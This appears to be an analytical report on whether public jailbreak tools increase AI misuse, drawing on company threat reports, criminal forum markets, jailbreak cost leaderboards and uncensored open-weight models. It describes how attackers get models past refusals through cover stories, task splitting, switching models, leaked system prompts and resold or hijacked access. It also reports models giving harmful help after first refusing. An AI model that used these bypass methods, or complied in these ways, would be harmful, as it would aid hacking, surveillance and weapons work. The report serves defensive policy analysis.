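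Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read the report behind the order at Anthropic's request and said she was not paid for it. In a passage from The Atlantic quoted on Simon Willison's Weblog (2026), she says testers got Fable 5 to help repair deliberately insecure code after it initially refused. She considered this "the model working as intended" for defensive work. Her assessment covers only this report, not Pliny's claim.

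News of the jailbreaks spread more widely than the objections to them. *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026), a post on the widely read security blog Schneier on Security, stated as fact that someone had bypassed the model's restriction on cyberattacks. The post contained no new test, but a count of online jailbreak reports would have included it.

### Why stars, downloads and posts measure attention

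A jailbreak tool's popularity is weak evidence that it is dangerous or useful, though people often cite it to show one or the other. A GitHub star is little more than a bookmark, and a download shows only that somebody obtained a copy. That person may be a student who never runs the tool or a criminal who runs it thousands of times.

Forum membership is also a poor measure of how many people use jailbreaks. The Reddit forum devoted to ChatGPT jailbreaks had about 13,500 members when Shen and colleagues studied it, but the jailbreaks they collected there came from only 183 accounts. Some of the other members probably copied prompts without posting, and others may have joined out of curiosity.

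Online discussion of a technique can fall while its use rises. On the Cambridge forums, discussion of using AI to write articles for spam websites peaked early and then declined steadily. The researchers think people may have stopped asking for advice because the methods worked. Flashpoint reports that more criminals now run AI tools on their own computers and need public forums less. A drop in posts about a jailbreak tool could therefore mean that people had lost interest in it, that it had stopped working, or that its users had learned all they needed.

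Prices may be more informative, because a buyer has to want the result enough to pay for it. In 2023 one forum seller charged $1 for a fake nude image of a real person, or $75 for 90. The Cambridge researchers suggest tracking such prices over time to measure how well safeguards work, since effective safeguards should make the service more expensive to provide. Prices could also be used to measure the effect of releasing a tool. If a free tool makes jailbreaking much easier, sellers of jailbroken services should have to lower their prices soon after its release. Prices could also fall because uncensored models had improved, so the comparison would need to include services that the tool does not affect.

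## What investigations of AI misuse show attackers using

AI companies can see the requests that attackers send to a model and the answers they get back, which forum researchers cannot. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI publish summaries of harmful accounts they have investigated. The summaries focus on who the attackers were and what they did, so learning how each attacker got the model's help requires reading the cases one at a time. In the cases from 2026 where a company gives the method, attackers mostly told the model a cover story, broke the work into pieces or simply asked. The companies report no released jailbreak tool in any of these cases, but in about half of the largest set of cases, the company doesn't say how the attacker got help.

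### How attackers got help from Claude

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) is the most detailed of these reports. It describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas: hacking, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and illicit distillation, in which a rival secretly trains its own model on Claude's answers. The table leaves out distillation because it is a way of copying a model rather than getting help with a crime. The other six areas contain 36 cases.

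| How the attacker got Claude's help | Cases |
|---|---|
| Published jailbreak or jailbreak tool | 0 |
| Own pretext, persona or rewording | 5 |
| Task split into harmless-looking parts | 5 |
| Move to a less guarded model | 2 |
| No bypass needed | 5 |
| Not stated | 19 |
| Total | 36 |

Each case appears once, under the method that Anthropic describes most clearly, and some of the sorting took judgement. In three of the "not stated" cases, for example, attackers gave Claude a persona, but they used it to impersonate an activist, check a draft or pursue a standing political mission. Anthropic doesn't say that the persona got them past a refusal. Moving these three cases would raise the second row to eight and lower "not stated" to 16, but it would not change the zero.

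The attackers who relied on their own wording were often refused at first. When a Chinese security account asked for a weekly report on suppressing unrest, Claude declined, but after further prompting it produced guidance that named ten private citizens to target for "control". A Turkish technology company was using Claude to build an election-manipulation service aimed at Malaysia. When Claude identified one document as material for political defamation, the user negotiated milder wording and carried on.

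One attacker avoided refusals by hiding its harmful purpose. A Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake dating profiles and chat with at least 25,000 people in two weeks. Its instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and no single conversation revealed that the studio was deceiving its customers for money.

Splitting a task works similarly, because the model receives only one innocent-looking piece at a time. Claude refused nine out of ten overtly malicious requests from an Iranian user who was building malware and fake login pages. The safeguards were less consistent when the user divided the work into small web-development jobs spread over later sessions. All four groups that used Claude to develop weapons systems also split their work. One of them, in Yemen, test-fired a guided rocket and returned to Claude within hours to ask why the test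 had apparently failed.

Splitting a task requires no special software, but the attacker must know enough to divide it sensibly and combine the results. Anthropic notes that the weapons developers already had expertise and hardware. A beginner might not know how to split up a rocket guidance program, so a tool that made the model answer the whole question at once could help them more, but few beginners appear in these cases.

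In five cases the attackers didn't need to bypass any safeguards, so a jailbreak tool would have been of little use. Three were biology projects that Anthropic's safeguard classifiers allowed, two of them because the classifiers look for known weapons of mass destruction rather than new toxins. In the fourth case, two Iranian surveillance units found that Claude refused to profile people but would often build software for doing so. In the fifth, a Russian buyer of restricted goods asked for price quotes and supplier lists, and each request looked mundane.

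The method is missing for 19 cases, including all five hacking cases. The attackers in those five include a Russian espionage group, affiliates of the extortion gang ShinyHunters and a lone French-speaking activist who got inside at least 14 organisations. Anthropic explains how these attackers organised their AI agents and, in several cases, stole other customers' access to Claude, but not why Claude agreed to break into computers. The attackers may have posed as hired testers or used a jailbreak from a public tool, or Claude may never have refused. This is the table's most important gap, because hacking is the area where a jailbreak tool could lead to harm in the fewest steps.

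A larger Anthropic dataset has the same gap. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. It matches 13,873 observations of their activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attack techniques. Two thirds of the accounts (560) used Claude to develop malware, and 80% worked through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Safeguards are meant to stop much of this work, but ATT&CK classifies only what attackers do to their victims, so it has no category for how they got a model to help.

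Guru and colleagues also scored each account's risk, and the share at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. The data don't support attributing this rise to the jailbreak tools released in those months, because Guru and colleagues don't record who used one. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. They also chose accounts with enough detail to classify, which may differ from the other accounts Anthropic banned.

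### An automated search by a rival lab

The activity most like using an automated jailbreak tool appears in the distillation cases. Claude normally shows users only a summary of its reasoning, because the full text would be valuable for training a competing model. One AI lab sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique, to find out which would make it reveal the full reasoning. Most failed, but the lab then used the ones that worked in a much larger campaign.

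Jailbreak tools also try many inputs and keep the ones that work. Anthropic doesn't say whether the lab invented its techniques or took some from published research. Either way, an organisation with engineers and money could run its own search. A free tool would save it some work, but might be the only way for a person without those resources to search at all.

Another lab, the Chinese company Zhipu, tried to extract hacking skills from Claude Fable 5 but gave up because of its safeguards. Zhipu's staff switched to an older Claude model and another US company's best model because they thought those had weaker safeguards. This supports Timm and colleagues' point that an attacker refused by one model can look for another.

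Only one case of misuse that Anthropic describes, a distillation case, involved Fable or the more powerful Mythos models. Either the safeguards on those models worked or the attackers who got past them escaped notice. The cases therefore contain almost no information about how criminals behave when they need help from a model that is very hard to jailbreak.

### Cover stories and refusals at Google and OpenAI

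In its January 2025 report *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI*, Google said attackers had mostly used its Gemini model to work more productively. The company also described a handful of failed attempts to get past Gemini's safeguards with publicly available jailbreak prompts. These were prompts that people could copy and paste, not automated tools, and the models have changed a great deal since.

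Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) reports that attackers had by then moved on to using malware with AI built into it. The bypasses Google has described since then are simple and mostly homemade. The February 2026 edition describes how the Chinese hacking group APT31 told Gemini that it was a security researcher trying out an attack framework, a claim an honest researcher could also make. The group then asked for help analysing weaknesses in specific American targets.

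Some attackers don't need a pretext. While running, the HONESTCUE malware sends Gemini a request for a short program that downloads and opens a file, then uses that program to install more malware. Many ordinary programs download and open files, and Google Threat Intelligence Group considers it unlikely that anyone would judge the request malicious without knowing where it came from.

Google also reports refusals. Another Chinese group, UNC795, used Gemini several days a week to fix code and do research. When the group tried to create prohibited capabilities, it triggered the safety systems and Gemini did not comply. Google doesn't say whether the group then got the same help elsewhere.

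The May edition of the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) records some of what Guru and colleagues could not. It classifies attackers' methods using MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks involving AI that has a separate entry for jailbreaks. Under that entry, Google lists only the use of expert personas and false stories. One group, for instance, gave Gemini an invented scenario in which the model was a network security expert examining a router. The list shows which methods Google's investigators thought worth reporting, but not how often attackers used them.

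OpenAI's cases contain even less sign of sophisticated jailbreaking. Six of the seven named cases in its *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) consist mainly of ordinary work such as translating messages, writing social media posts and drafting emails. Romance scammers in Cambodia used ChatGPT to write advertisements and manage their staff, and some gave their occupation as "scammer" when asking for tax advice. A few requests in another scam were more obviously suspicious, including one for a fake membership card for the New York State Bar Association. OpenAI doesn't explain how the scammers got the model to make it.

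The seventh case shows that a refusal doesn't always stop an operation. In October 2025 a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, and the model refused. About two weeks later the same user asked it to polish a progress report on clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. OpenAI found matching posts online, though hardly anyone had viewed them. If the user had jailbroken ChatGPT to get the plan, OpenAI's logs would have recorded a successful bypass, even though the campaign would have happened without it.

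OpenAI's earlier reports on hacking had similar findings. In October 2025 the company found accounts linked to Russian-speaking criminal groups that were trying to develop password-stealing programs and other malware. According to IT Brew (2025), the models refused requests that were clearly malicious and had no legitimate use. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports no evidence that the company's models gave attackers new offensive capabilities, but it assessed models that are now several generations old.

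### Why an attack framework is not a jailbreak tool

Attackers do use some public AI software. In November 2025 Anthropic exposed a suspected state-sponsored campaign whose operators used Claude Code to hack largely autonomously. They did this with scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it run other programs, store what it has found and pass work between several agents. According to Anthropic, public frameworks such as PentAGI now provide much of that scaffolding to anyone who downloads them. Anthropic found that the French-speaking activist had frameworks of this kind, as did a Russian-speaking extortionist who attacked about thirty AI companies in four days.

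A framework like PentAGI helps a model carry out a long attack by connecting it to scanners and other hacking programs and keeping track of the results. If the model refuses to attack a stranger's website, the framework doesn't in itself change that. A jailbreak tool looks for an input that makes the model comply, but a person who has jailbroken a chatbot and has no framework still has to carry out each step of the attack.

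A framework may also act like a jailbreak, because it breaks an attack into many small steps that a model may treat as routine security testing. Professional testers use these frameworks too, so an attacker can mention one to support a cover story. APT31, for example, claimed to be trying out Hexstrike, which connects AI models to hacking tools. Neither Anthropic nor Google has measured whether models refuse less often when a request comes through a framework.

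The spread of these frameworks is therefore good evidence that attackers adopt public AI tools, much as earlier attackers adopted Metasploit, but weaker evidence that the frameworks increased the number of attacks. Anthropic says that several operations in its report ran on public frameworks or on software derived from them, but it gives no exact count and cannot show what those attackers would have done without them. Other groups built their own frameworks. The French-speaking activist, working alone with Claude's help, had also written a scanner for stolen access keys and a search engine for leaked personal data, and might have been able to write a framework too.

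Google Threat Intelligence Group lists 11 other public tools that attackers use to register AI accounts in bulk, combine several accounts into one service or hide who is using them. It also describes attackers experimenting with a public add-on for Claude Code that contains records of more than 85,000 past software flaws, which help the model analyse code more like an expert.

None of these named tools is a jailbreak generator. That absence is more informative than it would be in a report that named no software, because the list suggests that attackers do not avoid public tools in general and that Google is willing to identify the ones it finds. But a jailbreak generator may be harder for Google to detect. Google can spot bulk registration and shared accounts from sign-ups and network traffic, while a jailbreak tool may leave only the text of its prompts, which can look as if a person wrote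 them.

### Bypasses sold as products

A few sellers offer services that get around safeguards, so their customers don't need any skill at jailbreaking. The best-documented example is an attack product that a Russian-speaking forum user known as Trim built on Claude. Mascellino bases his account on research by Cato CTRL, the research unit of the security company Cato Networks.

On 31 March 2026 Trim posted a tutorial describing six methods for getting past the safeguards of Claude Opus. Another forum user replied in technical detail to confirm that they worked. Trim claimed that one of them succeeded in 90% of attempts, and suggested three other models to use when Claude refused. By 21 June he had a website scanner called AI Pentest Checker, which combined Claude and a Chinese model, GLM-5, with 14 ordinary scanning tools. He said he had bought access to Claude from a reseller on Telegram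 for $4.

Trim's bypass appears to have drawn on his own set of methods and a leaked system prompt for Fable 5. Mascellino doesn't say whether Trim invented the methods or collected them from others. Trim said he had derived the product's core instructions from the leaked prompt. Knowing a model's standing instructions can help an attacker write requests that avoid them. Pliny the Liberator had publicly posted an alleged copy of the prompt after the model's launch on 9 June, but nothing shows that Trim used that copy.

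If Trim used the leaked material, it went from public release to a criminal product within two weeks. Even then, it would be unclear how much difference the release made. He probably could have built some version of the product without the leak, since he had published his six methods more than two months before Fable 5 came out and the product ran on a different model, Claude Opus 4.8. The leak may have made the product more reliable, or it may only have given him something to advertise.

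Nearly all of these details are the seller's claims about his own product. Trim promised a report on a target's weaknesses in under ten minutes and offered free access to the first 50 testers. Mascellino reports no sales or victims. The case shows how quickly one person could go from teaching jailbreaks to packaging them as a product, but it doesn't show how much harm the product did.

Xanthorox, another criminal service, was advertised as a custom-built AI that ran on the seller's own computers. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that it actually used several commercial models, including Gemini, connected through four open-source programs. Google says the commercial models were jailbroken but doesn't say where the jailbreak came from. Once again, none of the public software that investigators identified was a jailbreaking tool. Three of the four programs let users chat with models or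 write code with them, and the fourth is Hexstrike.

Lin and colleagues' study *Malla* found a similar market in 2023. Some of the criminal services it examined ran on uncensored models, while others sent jailbreak prompts to commercial ones. A seller who relies on jailbreaks needs only one that works to serve many customers. A public tool that helps the seller replace a jailbreak an AI company has blocked could therefore help customers who never download the tool.

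Other services avoid the need for a jailbreak. Anthropic investigated a platform that gave dozens of life scientists, some with military links, access to Claude from countries where the company doesn't offer it. Some of the scientists sought help with experiments that could make the chikungunya virus more dangerous. When Anthropic's classifiers blocked such requests, the developer altered the platform to send them to a competitor's more permissive model. He also wrote a test to check that requests Claude would normally refuse didn't reach it. To get Claude to write much of the code, he described the work as a way to reduce unnecessary refusals. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days.

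Organisations can also share a bypass without selling or publishing it, so a search of public forums would miss it. One Chinese state security bureau wrote a manual on using AI for surveillance, which included a prompt telling Claude to act as an intelligence analyst serving the state. Anthropic doesn't show that Claude needed this role to comply, and in one of the linked cases Claude had complied over many sessions without being blocked by any safeguard.

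### Why the companies' cases are not a fair sample

The companies choose which cases to publish, and Anthropic says that its cases are the most notable and novel ones rather than typical misuse. This selection probably leaves out many of the people most likely to use a released tool, such as somebody who copies a jailbreak from a website and asks for a phishing email. It also favours spies, professional criminals and engineers, who are most able to find their own way around a refusal.

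Investigators are also more likely to catch some methods than others. They can recognize a crude cover story when they read it, but if a tool produced a jailbreak that fooled both the model and the systems that flag harmful requests, the company might never open an investigation. The published cases could therefore overrepresent the least successful methods.

Each company mainly sees how its own models are used. In May 2026 Google reported that criminals had planned a mass attack using a previously unknown software flaw, and concluded from the style of the code that an AI model had helped find and exploit it. Google doesn't believe the model was Gemini. Its investigators had the finished code but not the conversation that produced it, so they couldn't tell whether the criminals had jailbroken the model. Companies do exchange tips, and one from OpenAI led Anthropic to a political operation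 in Kenya. But when attackers run an open-weight model on their own computers, nobody else can see their prompts.

A company that knows which jailbreak an attacker used has good reason not to name it, because other people might try it. Companies have more reason to withhold a powerful, reusable jailbreak than a weak cover story that anybody could invent, so cases involving powerful jailbreaks are likely to be labeled "not stated."

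Commercial interests may affect the reports too. All three companies sell access to their models and benefit if readers believe that the safeguards work. Anthropic also competes with the Chinese labs it accuses of distillation. Its admissions of failure are more convincing because they are embarrassing and it had no obvious motive to invent them. It states that its safeguards performed unevenly in the Chinese surveillance cases and blocked many but not all of the requests from the rocket builders in Yemen.

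### What the absence of released tools can show

The cases show that attackers can carry out serious misuse without a released jailbreak tool. In 17 of its 36 cases, Anthropic gives enough detail to see another way the attacker got help or avoided needing it.

These cases can't show that attackers never use the tools. Suppose the 17 cases were a random sample of serious misuse and Anthropic would have named a released tool whenever it found one. If attackers used one in 16% of all such misuse, there would still be about a 5% chance of finding none in 17 cases. If they used one in 5% of it, the chance would be about 42%. Even under these generous assumptions, the zero in the table is reasonable evidence against widespread use but very weak evidence against occasional use. The sample is not actually random, and companies have reasons to leave out the tools' names. Attackers could have used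 released tools in several of the 19 unexplained cases or in none of them.

A tool can also contribute to misuse without appearing in anyone's logs. Someone might use it to find a working prompt and post that on a forum, where an attacker copies it by hand. An investigator would then see a person pasting text into a chatbot. Trim's customers would be even further removed, since they would see only a website scanner.

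Even if Anthropic found that the ShinyHunters affiliates had used a public jailbreak tool, that wouldn't show how much difference the tool made. The other cases suggest that many attackers without such a tool would have tried a new pretext, smaller requests or a different model.

Companies could answer much more of this question with records they already hold. Guru and colleagues worked from a written summary of each of the 832 accounts they studied. Anthropic could add to each summary how the user got past the safeguards, with separate labels for "did not need to" and "unknown", and publish monthly totals without describing any technique. Those totals would give researchers some of the before-and-after counts needed for an event study of a tool's release.

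## What attackers can do without a released tool

Without a released tool, an attacker can still write a jailbreak by hand, run an uncensored model, subscribe to a criminal chatbot, use someone else's account or look for a model that refuses less. Releasing a tool changes misuse only to the extent that the tool is better than the best of these options. Several cost less than $100, and some are free. These options are good enough for much of today's computer crime, but perhaps not for attacks that only the most capable models can carry out.

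### Finding a jailbreak with public techniques

Attackers who use older models may need to do little more than keep trying. Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike said that the safeguards on these models are easy to overcome, and that starting a new session and trying again had worked well enough for many groups. Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, quotes him on an attack against a healthcare organisation in Argentina. The attacker gave an AI agent only basic instructions, and the agent found and exploited a flaw within 90 minutes.

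For newer models, the best price estimates come from FAR.AI's leaderboard. In July 2026, Timm and colleagues tried each of their 1,000 random and 500 expert-made jailbreaks on eight harmful requests in each of five fields: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. If a jailbreak worked on at least half of the requests in a field, they tried it on 24 new ones. If it passed again, it had to work on at least 75% of the full set of 72 requests to count as universal.

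| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random attempts | Universal jailbreaks from 500 expert attempts | Average cost per jailbreak in the random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

The random search succeeded about once every 16 attempts on Grok 4.5 and once every 56 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The expert's choices would usually have succeeded within two or three attempts, so a person with that much experience has little need for an automated search on either model.

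The costs in the table are averages over a search that continued after its first success. Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost for an attacker who stops after finding one reliable jailbreak in a single field. It was $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These estimates are higher than the averages because the attacker has to test each promising jailbreak more thoroughly, and because many of the successful ones were variations on the same idea. They exclude biology, where the random search found no universal jailbreak for any of the four models. FAR.AI's summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, is therefore wrong to say that $58 was enough to get harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every field.

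For an attacker without the toolkit, these prices show which models are harder to break but not what breaking them would cost.

The test also leaves out the most powerful automated jailbreak tools, which adapt their attacks to the target's responses. The zeros for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol therefore apply only to fixed attacks. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for the older GPT-5.5 either, although UK AISI had found one within six hours in April. OpenAI may have fixed that jailbreak by July, but the contrast suggests that specialists can find jailbreaks that a search through known techniques misses. The counts for the weaker models may also be too low, because the automated scoring missed about 24% of the successful jailbreaks that human reviewers identified.

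Prices like these go out of date quickly. In August, F5 Labs (2026), the research group of a company that sells security products, placed Grok 4.5 at the bottom of its security ranking. Its successor, Grok 4.7 High, ranks third in F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, with a score of 93.31 out of 100. F5 uses a different test, so the score can't be converted into a price, but $58 is unlikely to buy a universal jailbreak for the newer model.

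Attackers can't count on even a weakly defended leading model to help them without a jailbreak. Timm and colleagues gave each model 360 harmful requests, ten times each, without a jailbreak. Grok 4.5 gave at least one harmful answer to 15 of the requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol to one each, and Fable 5 to none. Switching from one leading company's model to another's can make a jailbreak easier to find, but an attacker who wants to avoid refusals altogether has to use a model from outside the leading companies.

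### Uncensored models

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (Garcia, May and colleagues, 2026) found 3,471 original uncensored models published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026, along with 8,164 compressed copies that are easier to run on ordinary computers. About 41% of the entries had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on many laptops.

These models are free to download. Anyone without a suitable computer can use a hosted one. Venice.ai, for example, charges $0.20 per million tokens (short pieces of text) sent to an uncensored model.

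An earlier study, *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025), counted 8,608 repositories of modified models and found that the 20 most popular providers accounted for nearly 86% of downloads. The two studies searched in different ways, so the difference between their totals does not measure growth. Downloads also do not show how many people use the models for crime. People run the models on their own machines, as WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* notes, so criminal use is hard to observe.

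Garcia and colleagues' data provide something close to a test of this report's question, because in late 2025 a programmer released Heretic, a free tool that removes a model's refusals with a single command. Removing them had previously required a working knowledge of the model's internals. Before the release, people published about 89 original uncensored models a month, which rose to about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it. The number of people making them rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

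Heretic probably caused much of that increase, since it accounted for 54% of new models in early 2026. But if that share held for the whole period, other methods produced about 155 models a month, well above the earlier average of 89, so production may have been growing anyway. A few of those 155 could also be Heretic models, since some makers don't state their method.

The effect on use is much less clear. Garcia and colleagues found 1,643 applications on GitHub that use or recommend an uncensored model. People were creating about 30 of these a month in mid-2024 and 140 to 188 a month by late 2025. But the growth sped up in mid-2025, before Heretic existed. Garcia and colleagues link the growth to Ollama, a program that lets people install and run a model with one command. This suggests that a shortage of uncensored models had not been holding developers back. However, the evidence is based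 only on timing, and the study doesn't compare these applications with ones built on ordinary models, which may have multiplied just as fast.

Garcia and colleagues used an AI model to classify the applications, and it labeled 411 of them, or 25%, as explicitly malicious. No person checked the model's accuracy. Someone can also publish a malicious program that nobody uses in an attack.

Uncensored models are hard to withdraw. One account that had published 936 compressed copies of them disappeared from Hugging Face after Garcia and colleagues collected their data, but other people's copies remain available.

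However, a model that complies with a request may not be able to fulfill it. Sokhansanj found that modified models with 14 billion parameters sometimes complied with unsafe requests as often as models five times their size. Removing refusals doesn't add to a small model's knowledge of chemistry or hacking, so its answer may be worthless.

Larger open-weight models are more useful to attackers. To list the harmful details that a successful answer might contain, Timm and colleagues put every request in their test to a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model. They filtered its answers for compliance but not accuracy, so the answers might not have worked. Still, the researchers got detailed responses in all five fields without jailbreaking any company's hosted model.

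### Subscriptions and other people's accounts

Criminals also sell uncensored models as a service. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) describes an investigation by the security company Sophos into one such service, Luciferus, a chatbot marketed as an alternative to jailbreaking ChatGPT or Claude. A user of the hacking forum Exploit advertised it on 24 August 2026. The forum post offered subscriptions at $35, $55 and $75 a month, while the service's website listed prices from $22 to $47.14.

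The seller claimed that Luciferus ran on its own 120-billion-parameter model. Sophos could not verify this and thought, with low confidence, that the service used Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. If so, subscribers are paying for convenience, since anyone can download Qwen for free. Sophos asked the cheapest version for a simple program to control someone else's computer, and it supplied source code. The researchers did not run the code, so their test does not show whether it works. The prices are asking prices, and Markovic gives no sales figures.

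Subscribers don't have to maintain a jailbreak. For someone with little technical skill who wants basic malware, a $22-a-month subscription may be a better deal than a free jailbreak tool that takes some effort to run and needs a paid account with an AI company.

Attackers can also hijack other people's AI models, so that the owner pays for the computing and the attackers avoid having their own accounts banned. In the summer of 2026, the security company Symantec set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI model, and attackers sent it the full instructions for an AI agent. The agent was meant to use hijacked models to scan for targets, steal data and install software that mines cryptocurrency, for up to 100,000 steps without human approval. Markovic (2026) reports in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* that the decoy received more than 127,000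 requests, but most came from people looking for exposed models or trying stolen keys.

SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports that 293 days of scanning found 175,000 publicly accessible computers running open-weight models in 130 countries, with about 23,000 of them responsible for most of the activity. Nearly half could use tools, for example to run code, which an attacker's agent would need to do.

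A hijacked commercial model can still refuse requests, so the operators Symantec studied had written a jailbreak into their instructions. Stolen and resold accounts therefore make a jailbreak tool more useful, because they remove the cost of failed attempts and the risk of a ban, two of the main deterrents to a long automated search.

| Option | Price | Does the attacker still need a jailbreak? |
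|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro | $58 or $278 to find a jailbreak with FAR.AI's toolkit, plus normal use | Yes |
| Uncensored model on the attacker's computer | Free, apart from the computer | No |
| Uncensored model hosted by Venice.ai | From $0.20 per million tokens read | No |
| Luciferus | $22 to $75 a month | Apparently not |
| Resold access to Claude | $4, according to Trim, the seller of AI Pentest Checker | Yes |
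| Hijacked model | Nothing, because the owner pays | Only if the model has safeguards |

Attackers already use several of these options. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. The attackers combined public attack frameworks with what the agency called "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell unauthorised access to commercial models. The NCSC didn't say how many attackers used each. Attackers who ran open-weight models could have chosen one that doesn't refuse, though those who bought resold access may also have needed jailbreaks.

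### Where a tool would make the most difference

These prices suggest that a released tool adds little when a model is either very easy or very hard to jailbreak. The tool saves attackers a small sum on an easy model, which most of them could have paid, and it may not find a jailbreak on a very hard one. It could have the largest effect on models of intermediate difficulty, which a specialist can jailbreak with effort but most attackers cannot. Nobody has tested this inference by counting attackers.

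Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 attackers would each spend up to $500 to jailbreak a model.

| Invented example | Cost without the tool | Cost with the tool | Attackers who get in only because of the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly defended model | $50 | $5 | 0 |
| Moderately defended model | $5,000 | $100 | 1,000 |
| Strongly defended model | $500,000 | $20,000 | 0 |

The tool saves the most money on the strongly defended model, but nobody in the example can afford the remaining $20,000. The tool makes the most difference when it brings the cost below what attackers will pay. Real attackers have different budgets, so the effect would shrink gradually as defenses become very strong or very weak. A government could afford to jailbreak the strongly defended model, and some people would give up on the weakly defended one if it took an afternoon's work. Attackers who save money on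 each jailbreak might also attack more often.

Even in the middle row, the 1,000 attackers might have done the same harm with an uncensored model, in which case the release would add no misuse.

When UK AISI's specialists needed six hours to break GPT-5.5, it may have been a model that experts could break but less skilled people could not. A public tool that did the same work overnight could have let those people break it too. A tool's effect can also change between versions of a model. If Grok 4.7 is as well defended as F5's score implies, a tool that would have made little difference for Grok 4.5 could matter more for Grok 4.7, provided that it still works.

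### When the alternatives are not good enough

Cheap substitutes don't help an attacker whose task only the best hosted models can do. For example, someone looking for an unknown flaw in well-protected software gains nothing from a chatbot that agrees to help but fails to find one. On this view, jailbreak tools will add more harm as the best models gain more dangerous abilities, even if people can download many uncensored models.

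In 2026 comparisons, open-weight models were close to closed models in general ability but further behind in difficult hacking. Kimi 2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, came out in late January, about two months after Claude Opus 4.5 and six weeks after GPT-5.2. According to Lawfare, an independent evaluation found it competitive with both on structured cybersecurity tasks but worse at finding and exploiting flaws. In a July ranking by F5 Labs, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored within a few points of Claude Opus 4.8 on general capability but only 46.58 on security.

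In its August ranking, F5 described the gap between open and closed models as narrowing, which is evidence against substitutes falling behind. But the best models have kept improving. On 1 December the NCSC announced that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by UK AISI, which contained no deliberately planted flaw. The agency called this "a significant step up in cyber capability", according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). How much a jailbreak tool matters depends mainly on how soon an open-weight or weakly defended model will be able to do the same, and the comparisons with Kimi and GLM-5.2 are too old to show that.

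Most attackers don't yet seem to need that much ability. The NCSC found nothing new in the weaknesses attackers had exploited since September, and said good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that the agents' tools gave a typical attacker no new capability, but made attacks faster, cheaper and more thorough. A cheap model is enough for that kind of work. The evidence may understate the demand for better models, since attackers can only use those they can access.

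The capability gap also limits how long a released tool can matter. If an open-weight model catches up with the best hosted one on a dangerous task after six months, a tool that jailbreaks the hosted model on its first day gives attackers at most a six-month lead on that task. In that time, attackers could still do serious damage with a new ability that defenders have not prepared for, and a tool that its developers keep updating could give attackers a similar lead with each new model.

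For now, the models that would give attackers the largest advantage are also among the hardest to jailbreak. Fable 5 entered F5's August ranking at the top for both capability and security, and FAR.AI's toolkit found no universal jailbreak for it. The capability-gap argument therefore applies mainly to a tool that can do what FAR.AI's could not, such as one that adapts to the target's responses. Releasing another collection of known techniques would mostly help attackers jailbreak models for which they already have substitutes.

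## How quickly AI companies fix known jailbreaks

A jailbreak tool adds to misuse only while the jailbreaks it finds keep working. AI companies can shorten that time because they run their models on their own servers, where one change applies to every user at once. In the few cases with public dates, companies took between one business day and about seven weeks to fix a reported flaw. Other known jailbreaks still worked when the company released its next model.

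### What a company can change

The quickest fix is usually to retrain a safeguard classifier, which is separate from the model and can be updated much more often. Piet and colleagues explain that retraining a leading model takes so much time and money that its built-in refusals are often months behind the latest jailbreaks. A new model also isn't always better at refusing. On OpenAI's test prompts about the most dangerous kinds of biology, GPT-5.6 Sol gave a safe response 94.3% of the time, compared with 95.8% for the older GPT-5.5, though the newer model refused fewer harmless questions.

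Other jailbreaks rely on gaps in the product around the model. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes more than a dozen flaws that UK AISI reported while testing the company's defences against biological misuse from May to August 2025. OpenAI fixed some by changing the product, some by changing how it enforced its rules, and some by training its classifiers further. The two teams met about once a week. The testers had access to prototypes and internal rules, and OpenAI had switched off its system for banning accounts, so the pace of these repairs is weak evidence of how the company handles reports from people it isn't working with.

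Companies also ban accounts, which stops one person but leaves the jailbreak working for everyone else who has it. Bans are more useful against people still searching for a jailbreak. By the end of the 2025 tests, UK AISI could still find universal jailbreaks, but it set off so many warnings that an ordinary attacker would probably have been banned before finding one. Someone whose automated tool searches through their own account runs the same risk, unlike someone who pastes in a finished prompt.

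Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic promises to remove every jailbreak. Both expect that universal jailbreaks will exist for any model and try to make them hard to find. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to find and fix jailbreaks, and acknowledges that this policy has drawbacks with customers.

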